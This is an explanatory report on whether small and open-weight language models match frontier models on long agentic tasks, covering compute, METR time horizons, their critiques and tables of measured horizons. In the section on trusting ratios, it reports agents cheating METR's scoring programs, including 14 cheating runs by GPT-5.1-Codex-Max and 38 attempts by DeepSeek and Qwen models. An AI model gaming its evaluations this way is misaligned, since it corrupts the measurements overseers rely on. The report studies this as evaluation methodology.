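# Whether small and open language models match frontier models on long agentic tasks

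## What is being compared, and what would count as a match

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from everything before it. For some years people mostly used these models to answer questions. Now they also use them as agents, which means giving the model a goal, such as fixing a bug in a large piece of software, and having it work in many steps, running commands, reading the results and choosing what to try next. The most capable agents run on models from a few companies with very large data centres. Anyone can download many other models, some of them small enough to run on a single graphics card. On short test questions, the best downloadable models often score close to the leading ones.

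Short questions can't show whether that closeness holds on work that would take a skilled person hours or days. If parity on short tests carried over to long work, developers with little computing power could soon do most of what the leaders do, and restricting a rival's chips would slow it less than a government might hope. The blogger scaling01 (2026) argues in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that two or three more years on the present trend would produce AI that does months or years of human software work, giving whoever has it a large strategic advantage. If parity does not carry over, published scores make small and open models look nearer to the frontier (the most capable models publicly available at a given date) than they are.

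### Agents, parameters and compute

An agent combines a model with a scaffold, which many papers call a harness. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, runs its commands, keeps notes between steps and recovers from errors. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that do long tasks, reports a recurring finding that the same model completes longer tasks in a better scaffold. An agent's score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka similarly says that the results of North Mini Code, a 30-billion-parameter coding model from Cohere, depend on its prompt format, tools and execution environment.

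Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model's context window is the number of tokens it can attend to at once. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from a task's horizon, by which they mean the number of decisions or actions it takes to finish. An agent with a short window can get through a long task if the scaffold keeps summarising, and a model with a huge window can still drift from its goal. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose weights Alibaba released in December 2026, has 35 billion. Both have a window of about a million tokens, but that is not evidence that both can finish a week's work.

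Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A "dense" model uses all of them for every token. Most of the large open models instead have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many blocks of parameters ("experts") and a router picks a few of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters, but only about 13 billion are active for any one token because the router picks two of eight experts. The amount of calculation depends on the number of active parameters, but the memory needed depends on the total, since the router may pick any expert for the next token.

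Training compute is the calculation that goes into producing a model. A common rule of thumb puts it, in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), at

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Inference compute is the calculation needed to run a trained model, roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, and Qwen4-35B-A3B has about 3 billion. Kimi K3 therefore needs about 35 times as much compute per token, so the smaller model could write about 35 tokens for each of Kimi K3's with the same compute. That leaves a lot of room for longer reasoning or repeated attempts. This estimate omits the compute used to attend to earlier text, which grows as a task gets longer, so the true ratio on long tasks will differ. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B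 with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) lists four levels of reasoning effort that users of the smaller model can choose from, plus the option of none.

### Small, open and cheaply trained are different things

Discussions of "open models catching up" tend to mix three comparisons: small models against large ones, open models against closed ones, and models trained with little compute against models trained with a lot. People confuse these comparisons because they overlap, but a model can easily be in the weaker group in one and the stronger group in another.

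An open-weight model is one that users can download, run and customise (Prothom Alo, *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, 2026). Open models can be large or small. The open model Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same number of parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, it takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which practically rules out running it on a single machine with consumer graphics cards (问舟, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, 2026). Qwen4-35B-A3B is open and small. It needs 18 gigabytes of memory, according to the headline of 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026).

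Closed models can be smaller than open ones. Their developers rarely publish sizes, so outsiders have to guess. scaling01 infers from a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 have around 1.5 trillion parameters, and cites estimates closer to 3 trillion for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. If those guesses are roughly right, Kimi K3 was at least as large as most of the closed models it competed with in July 2026. Its results are evidence about how open models compare with closed ones, but they don't help a developer who can only afford to run a 30-billion-parameter model. Alibaba has released the weights of its 35-billion-parameter model but not those of its 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship, Qwen4-Max.

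The table gives published sizes for some current models. Most of the figures come from a running catalogue by Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

| Model | Weights | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Mini | open | 26.4 billion | 3.4 billion |
| Qwen3.8-27B | open | 27 billion | 27 billion (dense) |
| North Mini Code | open | 30 billion | 3 billion |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | open | 35 billion, plus extra embeddings | about 3 billion |
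| Tencent Hy4 | open | 770 billion | 49 billion |
| Amazon Ergo | open | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | open | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | not published | not published |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | closed | not published | not published |

Parameter counts are less precise than they look. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with 31.75 billion parameters, of which either 3.31 or 3.75 billion are active, depending on whether one counts the input embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers. Alibaba's Qwen team lists Qwen4-35B-A3B on Hugging Face at 57 billion parameters rather than the 35 billion in its name; extra lookup tables for short runs of tokens probably account for most of the difference. Inkling 2 Mini has 3.4 billion active parameters but sends each token through its middle layers three times, so it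 does as much computation as a model with 5.4 billion. Raschka lists a model from Aleph Alpha with 78 billion parameters in total and only 3.46 billion active, which makes it small in computation but less so in memory. These differences matter when someone ranks two small models by parameter count, but not much when comparing Qwen4-35B-A3B with Kimi K3, since their total sizes differ 80-fold.

Training compute is the hardest of the three to compare, because developers seldom disclose it. Model size gives a hint, since developers fit the model to the compute they have. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a 688-billion-parameter model from a South Korean government programme, says the team set a budget for total parameters based on the compute available and chose the number of experts to meet it. But size is only a hint, because training compute also depends on how long a model is trained.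 By the rule of thumb above, a model with 3 billion active parameters takes as much compute to train as one with 104 billion if it sees about 35 times as many tokens. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro by putting Kimi K3 through a further large round of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which added training compute without changing the model's size. Distillation complicates the comparison further, because a small model that learns from the outputs of another developer's stronger model also benefits from the compute used to train that model.

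Methods also improve with time, so it is fairly common for a small new model to beat a large old one. The Decoder reported that Qwen3.6-27B, a dense model with 27 billion parameters, beat a much larger predecessor by 77.2 to 76.2 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software faults, and by 59.3 to 52.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work. Isolating the effect of size therefore requires comparing models from about the same date.

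### What "match" can mean

The most demanding meaning of a match is **the same level as today's frontier**. If a model matched in this sense on long tasks under fair conditions, anyone able to run it could do what customers of the leading companies can do now. The claim requires a comparison with the best current models, but many headlines are based on a comparison with a weaker one. Europa Press' *Alibaba lanza Qwen4-35B-A3B, un modelo abierto que se acerca a GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is accurate in saying that the small Qwen model comes close to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. On the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, 智东西 gives 25 for the Qwen model at its highest reasoning effort and 28 for Luna. But being close to Luna does not make a model close to the frontier. When Moonshot picked an OpenAI rival for its own flagship, it chose GPT-6 Astra.

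The claim also needs more than one test. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But 问舟 reports that the same model came 13th in Agent Arena, a ranking that draws on signs of success and failure in real users' long sessions. Results available in the same week could therefore support opposite conclusions about whether an open model matches the frontier. Developers also choose which test results to publish. Moonshot reported 35 for Kimi K3. By scaling01's count, the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12, and scaling01 observed that the set contained no long-context tests and no serious mathematics.

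A weaker meaning is matching **the level of an earlier frontier**, which is measured as a lag. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a score to when the weights of an open model with the same score became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model is released, so the 64-day figure was correct on 4 November 2026 but out of date a month later.

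A lag supports a claim about how fast abilities spread. Anyone with enough hardware may be able to do some months from now what only the leaders' customers can do today. The lag is a backward-looking gap, meaning how long ago the frontier stood where the follower stands now. scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. The forward-looking gap may be longer, and estimating it requires guesses about compute, talent and much else. The size of the lag also depends heavily on the index used. scaling01 estimates that Kimi K3 was about one and a half months behind at release on the Artificial Analysis index, which leans towards agent tasks and short coding problems, and about five months behind on an index from the research group Epoch AI that weights tests by difficulty. Both figures measure the lag behind the public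 frontier only, since companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka mentions.

The length of task that the best models can complete has been doubling about every four months, by scaling01's figure. If open models were four months behind on long tasks, they could complete tasks only half as long.

The third meaning is **good enough for a given job**, which sets a fixed bar. If a firm needs an agent to update its software dependencies, and a model that runs on a single graphics card does it reliably enough at a tolerable price, the model matches for that purpose, however much better frontier models have become. The same holds for harmful jobs. Once an openly available model can do one, the fact that a closed model could do it faster does little to reduce the concern. Being good enough for a job means a model can substitute for a frontier model in that job,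 not that it has the same general ability. Evidence for this has to come from the job itself, at the success rate the job requires. An agent that succeeds half the time may be fine for drafting code that someone will check but useless for changing a live payment system overnight.

### The claim to test

A common view of small and open models comes in two parts, which need different evidence.

1. Parity on short questions hides a gap in long work, and the gap persists as both sides improve.
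2. Only more computing power closes that gap.

Moonshot AI's own figures for Kimi K3 show how equal scores on short questions can hide a large difference on long tasks, and why it is risky to assume which model will do worse. Kimi K3, an open model, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 both scored 93.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. On SWE-Marathon, which sets much longer software tasks, Moonshot reports 42.0 for Kimi K3 and 14.0 for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, scored 91.2 on GPQA Diamond and 13.0 on SWE-Marathon. Moonshot compiled these numbers about its own model, and the scaffolds differed between models, so the exact ratios deserve little trust. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that closed models hold up over long tasks and open ones don't. A tie on GPQA Diamond is also weak evidence that two models are equally capable,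 because all six models in Moonshot's comparison scored between 91.0 and 94.1.

A small or open model that matched the frontier of its day on short questions, and also on long work under equal conditions, would count against the first part. Kimi K3 could be such a case for open models, but only a model like Qwen4-35B-A3B could be one for small models. Because the second part contains the word "only", it would not be established by showing that models with more compute do better on long tasks, which nearly everyone expects. It fails if a better scaffold, better training data or distillation closes the gap while compute stays fixed. It also doesn't specify whether the compute is for training or inference. If a small model could close the gap by writing 35 times as many tokens, more inference compute would be enough, and a developer who could never afford to train a frontier model might still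 be able to pay for that.

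## How the length of a task a model can complete is measured

Comparing models on short and long tasks requires a scale that runs from seconds to days. The most widely used one comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon is meaningful even to people who haven't seen the test, unlike a score of 60% on an ordinary test, which depends on how hard the questions are.

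### From a set of tasks to a success rate

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They began by collecting 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all scored by computer. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person about three seconds, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

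The parts of a task must also depend on one another for it to count as long. METR's running page of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of 1,000 one-hour maths problems. METR treats these as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a manager could split them among 1,000 people. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

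METR then pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks and times them. They generally get the same instructions as the agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the result. Kwa and colleagues recorded 558 human attempts at all but the very shortest tasks, and 286 of them succeeded. If a task has no usable human times, researchers or outside experts estimate its length.

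To test a model, METR puts it in a scaffold, adjusts the set-up on a few separate tasks, and runs the agent several times on each main task. Kwa and colleagues did about eight runs per task, and METR's page now gives six. Each run has a limit on time and tokens. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program, and check whether the token limit was high enough. METR scores every run as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, such as how fast a program runs, it sets the pass mark at human level. On the eight-hour machine-learning tasks, the agent has to match the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

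### The curve and a worked example

Success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each model's passes and fails:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · log2(h / t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, P is the model's chance of success, h is its 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls with length. The base-2 logarithm counts doublings, so it is −1 for a task twice as long as h. If t equals h, the logarithm is zero and P is one half. Fitting the curve means finding the h and b that make the observed successes and failures most likely, with less weight on each task from a large family of similar tasks.

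The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 0.8. At that point b · log2(h / t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

For example, *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025), gives METR's figures for OpenAI's o3, a frontier model in 2025, as 92 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. The first is 4.6 times the second, or 2.2 doublings, so b is 1.39 / 2.2, about 0.63, which means each doubling of task length roughly halves o3's odds of success. A four-hour task is 1.38 doublings longer than 92 minutes, so the exponent is 0.63 × 1.38 = 0.87 and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^0.87), just under 30%. For an eight-hour task, it is about 18%.

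Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, so a model often fails at tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon and sometimes succeeds at much longer ones. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The 80% figure matters more to anyone who needs an agent to work unsupervised. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The curve's estimate of about 35 seconds for o3's 99% horizon should therefore not be relied on.

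### What a time horizon does not mean

A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an agent can run. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a two-hour task in well under an hour.

The tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do half of all jobs, or half of any particular job.

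The human times also come from people who don't know the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Kwa and colleagues checked how much this matters on real issues from METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix them than the code's maintainers did, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. By those ratios, a task that takes a contractor eight hours could take someone who knows the code about half an hour to an hour and a half.

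A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length may succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) finds the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of model–task pairs, the runs all passed or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent and the fitted curves were right. Running an agent again on a task it has failed therefore helps less than the curve alone would suggest.

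### Three suites of tasks

METR has had to replace its tasks as models became too capable for them. The March 2025 suite had 170 tasks, 14 of which took eight hours or more. Kwa and colleagues used it to find that the 50% horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth from 2024.

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated how long the others take. The new tasks changed the results for old models too. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, though the two sets of models differed slightly. METR has also published several figures for o3, ranging from 78 to 121 minutes. Horizons are therefore comparable only if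 they come from the same version of the suite, and a gap of 20% or 30% between horizons from different versions means very little.

The second suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and the best models soon approached its limit. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Near the limit, there are too few failures on long tasks to determine the curve well, so the result depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate fell to nine hours when METR's analyst changed all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, even though this improved its record. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it fell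 more slowly as tasks got longer.

The third suite came in November 2026, with new, harder tasks that have checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on these tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year, so a model that matched the frontier of a year ago on this measure could handle tasks only a tenth as long as today's best models can.

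METR's update also included work that a computer can't easily score, and models did worse on it. The 27-hour figure is weak evidence of how well models do such work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR still rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on tasks that are hard to score will stay hard to establish.

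### Are the tasks too clean?

Unlike real projects, METR's tasks mostly don't involve other people, changing circumstances or mistakes that can't be undone. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged this and scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that no model in that analysis succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result.

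METR replies that models improved at a similar pace on the messier and the cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. It also found similar exponential trends in other domains, at different absolute levels. These findings are a reasonable defence of the trend, but they don't show that the measured task lengths apply to real work, and METR doesn't really claim that they do. Its own page calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real work and says that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. One model may also lose more performance than another when the work gets messy, and a horizon measured on clean tasks can't reveal that difference.

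### Too few long tasks

Some ranges of task length contain very few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the first suite had only six tasks lasting two to four hours for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore have lengthened its model's horizon by training on such contests, without making the model much better at anything else.

METR largely agrees that there are too few long tasks. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), it acknowledges that the tasks that most influenced the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less. In its modelling analysis, METR found that the choice of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. About 15% of the second suite was public, and leaving those tasks out cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by about 40%, from about 12 hours to just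 over seven. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at that type of work.

More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that just two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours, which could easily cost more than a million dollars.

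These uncertainties affect comparisons between models less than they affect the absolute numbers. Kwa and colleagues note that an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon, so the errors are largely correlated. If two models have done the same tasks, the ratio of their horizons is probably known more accurately than either horizon. The ratio is less reliable if one model has had special training on a kind of task that is common in the suite.

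### How good are the human times?

Witkin, who concludes that the graph "cannot be saved", is most critical of how METR handled the people it timed. METR recruited them mainly through its staff's professional network and got about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness, although it also gave bonuses for speed. METR's published error bars leave out the uncertainty in the human times.

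METR accepts several of the premises. It says on its page that the human times probably overestimate how long an expert would take. In a modelling analysis, it also tried to measure the noise in the times, and found that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of about four. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the tasks in the second suite rely on an expert's estimate. METR estimates that correcting for the noise might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though anything from no change to a 60% reduction is possible.

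The more recent *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, because a task that people often fail is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which is evidence against Witkin's argument that errors in the human times could distort the trend as well as the level. This evidence isn't conclusive, because ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time.

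Nguyen and Fithian found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, human time hardly predicts how difficult a task is for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Two weaker models with horizons of 5 and 20 minutes may be close to equal in ability, while the same fourfold ratio at two and eight hours would be a real difference.

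### Shorter horizons inside the companies

The newest criticism uses data from AI companies' own work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described agents that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's figures were more modest two months later. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference. A 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two to three hours on those research tasks, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

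*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) claims a much larger discrepancy. It puts the frontier's 80% horizon on METR's scale at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work, which would make OpenAI's internal 80% horizon about 12 minutes. But Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and METR never measured it. METR's result in November was up to 27 hours at 50% success. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, it would be around five or six hours, and the ratio to OpenAI's internal figure would be nearer 30 than 133.

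A thirtyfold gap would still need explaining. METR's existing answers explain a good part of it: horizons differ widely between kinds of work, agents do worse on messy tasks, and people who know a project are several times faster than the contractors whose times METR uses to measure task length. If OpenAI measured its tasks by its own researchers' time, this difference in speed alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18. Some tasks that employees give an agent may also be impossible as stated. Agents fail those tasks whatever their length, which shortens an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one. Naam also discusses this objection.

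Models also fell short in other tests on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. The two models in the title score highest on Epoch's index. If a small or open model matched the frontier on METR's tasks, which are self-contained, checkable technical work, a separate test would still be needed to show whether it also matched the frontier on work like Epoch's.

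## Task lengths measured for small and open models

METR has published time horizons for eight open-weight models released since the start of 2024. For each one, the best closed model at the time had a horizon between 1.5 and about 4 times as long. The newest of the eight came out in November 2025, so these results are good evidence about open models in 2025 but weak evidence about current ones.

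### The eight measurements

METR tested six of the models for a June 2025 report. They came from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. METR ran each model eight times on 131 tasks and concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable of autonomous work as frontier models from late 2024. According to the log on its results page, METR added OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November.

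The table compares each open model with the closed model that had the longest 50% horizon at about the same time. All horizons come from METR's first suite of tasks. Ranges in brackets after horizons are confidence intervals, and the last two columns give the closed model's horizon divided by the open model's.

| Open model | Released | Parameters (active) | 50% horizon, minutes | Best closed model, minutes | Closed lead at 50% | Closed lead at 80% |
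|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 72 billion (all) | 2 (1–5) | GPT-4o, 9 (4–18) | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Sept 2024 | 72 billion (all) | 5 (2–11) | o1-preview, 22 (11–40) | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 18 (9–35) | o1, 39 (18–82) | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 27 (14–51) | o1, 39 (18–82) | 1.5 | 1.4 |
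| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 23 (11–42) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 54 (28–89) | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 31 (13–64) | o3, 92 (46–169) | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 117 billion (5.1 billion) | 45 | GPT-5, 137 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 58 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 162 (75–350) | 2.8 | 2.5 |

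Closed models' lead over open models was smallest in January 2025, when R1 reached about two thirds of o1's time horizon. From May onwards, closed models' horizons were roughly three times as long. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, to be the most capable Chinese model at its release.

The size of the lead also depends on the date of comparison. When Kimi K2 Thinking came out, the best closed model was GPT-5, whose horizon was 2.4 times as long. Eighteen days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was five times as long as Kimi's. The fivefold figure is uncertain because the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) uses this result to illustrate how imprecise horizons are.

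### How far to trust the ratios

Horizons measured on the same tasks share much of their error, so the overlap between the intervals for R1-0528 and o3 is not a good reason to think the two models might be equal. In METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, leaving out seven faulty tasks raised both that model's horizon and GPT-5's by about 28%.

Some of METR's choices affect closed and open models differently. METR counts a run as a failure if the agent cheated. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max cheated in 14 runs, and counting those as successes would have lengthened its horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. None of the 38 cheating attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models earned full marks, so this rule probably makes the closed models' lead look smaller. On the other hand, the DeepSeek and Qwen horizons may be somewhat too short because METR spent only about a day adapting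 its set-up to each model, less than it had spent on some earlier models.

The number of relevant tasks is also small. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range where the best closed models of 2025 were pulling ahead. The published intervals are slightly too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the human times, which ErnestScribbler found widens them by 14%. A threefold lead could plausibly be twofold or fourfold, but it is much less likely that there is no lead, since the closed model came out ahead in all eight comparisons.

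### Only one of them is small

The large models in the table include Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active (Willison, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, 2025). Of these large models, only gpt-oss-120b needs little computation per token. It has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, according to *OpenAI* (2026), a test of the model by the recruitment-software company Recruitly. It still needs far more memory than a model like Qwen4-35B-A3B.

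Its horizon was a third of GPT-5's. R1-0528 and Kimi K2 Thinking came about equally close to the closed models released around the same time, but they have six or seven times as many active parameters. The two Qwen models had by far the shortest horizons, even though they are dense and so do the most computation per token of all eight. Across these models, horizon length was strongly related to release date and only weakly related to the number of active parameters.

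This is mildly encouraging for small models, but it is only one case, and OpenAI may also have distilled gpt-oss-120b from its own stronger models. All eight models have at least 72 billion total parameters, so these measurements don't cover the models of 25 to 35 billion parameters that people run on a single graphics card.

### The gap depends on the success rate

At a 50% success rate, o3's time horizon was three times as long as that of the open model R1-0528. At 80%, it was more than five times as long, at 20 minutes compared with just under four.

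The closed lead is larger at 80% success than at 50% for four of the open models and smaller for the other four, so the rest of the table doesn't support the conclusion that open models are simply less reliable. The narrowing is especially clear for Claude Opus 4.5, whose lead over Kimi K2 Thinking shrinks from fivefold at 50% to 2.3-fold at 80%, with horizons of 27 and 12 minutes.

The 80% figures are also noisier. R1-0528's interval runs from 1 to 11 minutes and o3's from 7 to 46. R1-0528 had a slightly shorter 80% horizon than the original R1, despite a longer one at 50%. It may be less reliable than R1 on easy tasks, or a few unlucky failures may have flattened the fitted curve.

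The forum user louismegatron used METR's curves to argue that people could match a closed model by running a cheaper open model twice. Kimi K2 Thinking's two horizons imply a success rate of about 29% on a task of 2 hours 42 minutes, the length at which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeds half the time. If two runs are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.71², or about 50%, the same as the closed model's. By the same calculation, matching Opus 4.5 at its 50% horizon would take slightly more than three runs.

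Commenters doubted that runs are independent. After looking at the results task by task, louismegatron accepted that the method was flawed. Beyond a certain length, Kimi K2 Thinking almost always failed, while the closed models still completed some tasks. Repeating a run helps little on a task the model can't do at all, but louismegatron still expects it to help on tasks that both models sometimes complete, as long as success is easy to check. Nguyen and Fithian's results also count against independence. A ratio of horizons can understate the difference on the longest tasks, where one model has some chance of success and the other has almost none.

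### Nothing newer than November 2025

As of September 2026, Kimi K2 Thinking was the latest open-weight model in METR's log. The enlarged suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has results only for closed models. It is unclear whether METR ran any open model on the harder tasks in its November 2026 update. Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models.

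The absence of newer open models from METR's page isn't evidence that they did badly. METR says it has limited capacity and prioritises evaluations that inform judgements about the risks of autonomous AI. One evaluation usually takes at least a week or two, and for an open model METR must also find a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps none of the data. The page also had no time horizons for two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

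The log, however, has no entry for Kimi K3, which has nearly three times as many parameters as Kimi K2 Thinking, or for any small model of 2026. Qwen4-35B-A3B came out only after METR's November update. Dividing the latest closed result, 27 hours, by the last open one, 58 minutes, gives a ratio of 28. That ratio can't replace the missing measurements, because the two models are about a year apart and METR measured them on different tasks.

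### From months behind to task length

Without direct measurements, the best available method is to start from a lag and convert it. Suppose the frontier's horizon doubles every D months. A model with a lag of L months has the horizon that the frontier had L months ago, so the frontier's horizon is now longer by

ratio = 2^(L / D)

The answer depends as much on the doubling time as on the lag. The columns below use four doubling times: METR's original seven months, Mozilla's 5.5 months for closed models, METR's 4.3 months from its enlarged suite, and the latest 3.6 months.

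| Lag | D = 7 months | D = 5.5 months | D = 4.3 months | D = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 4.4 months | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 8 months | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.7 |

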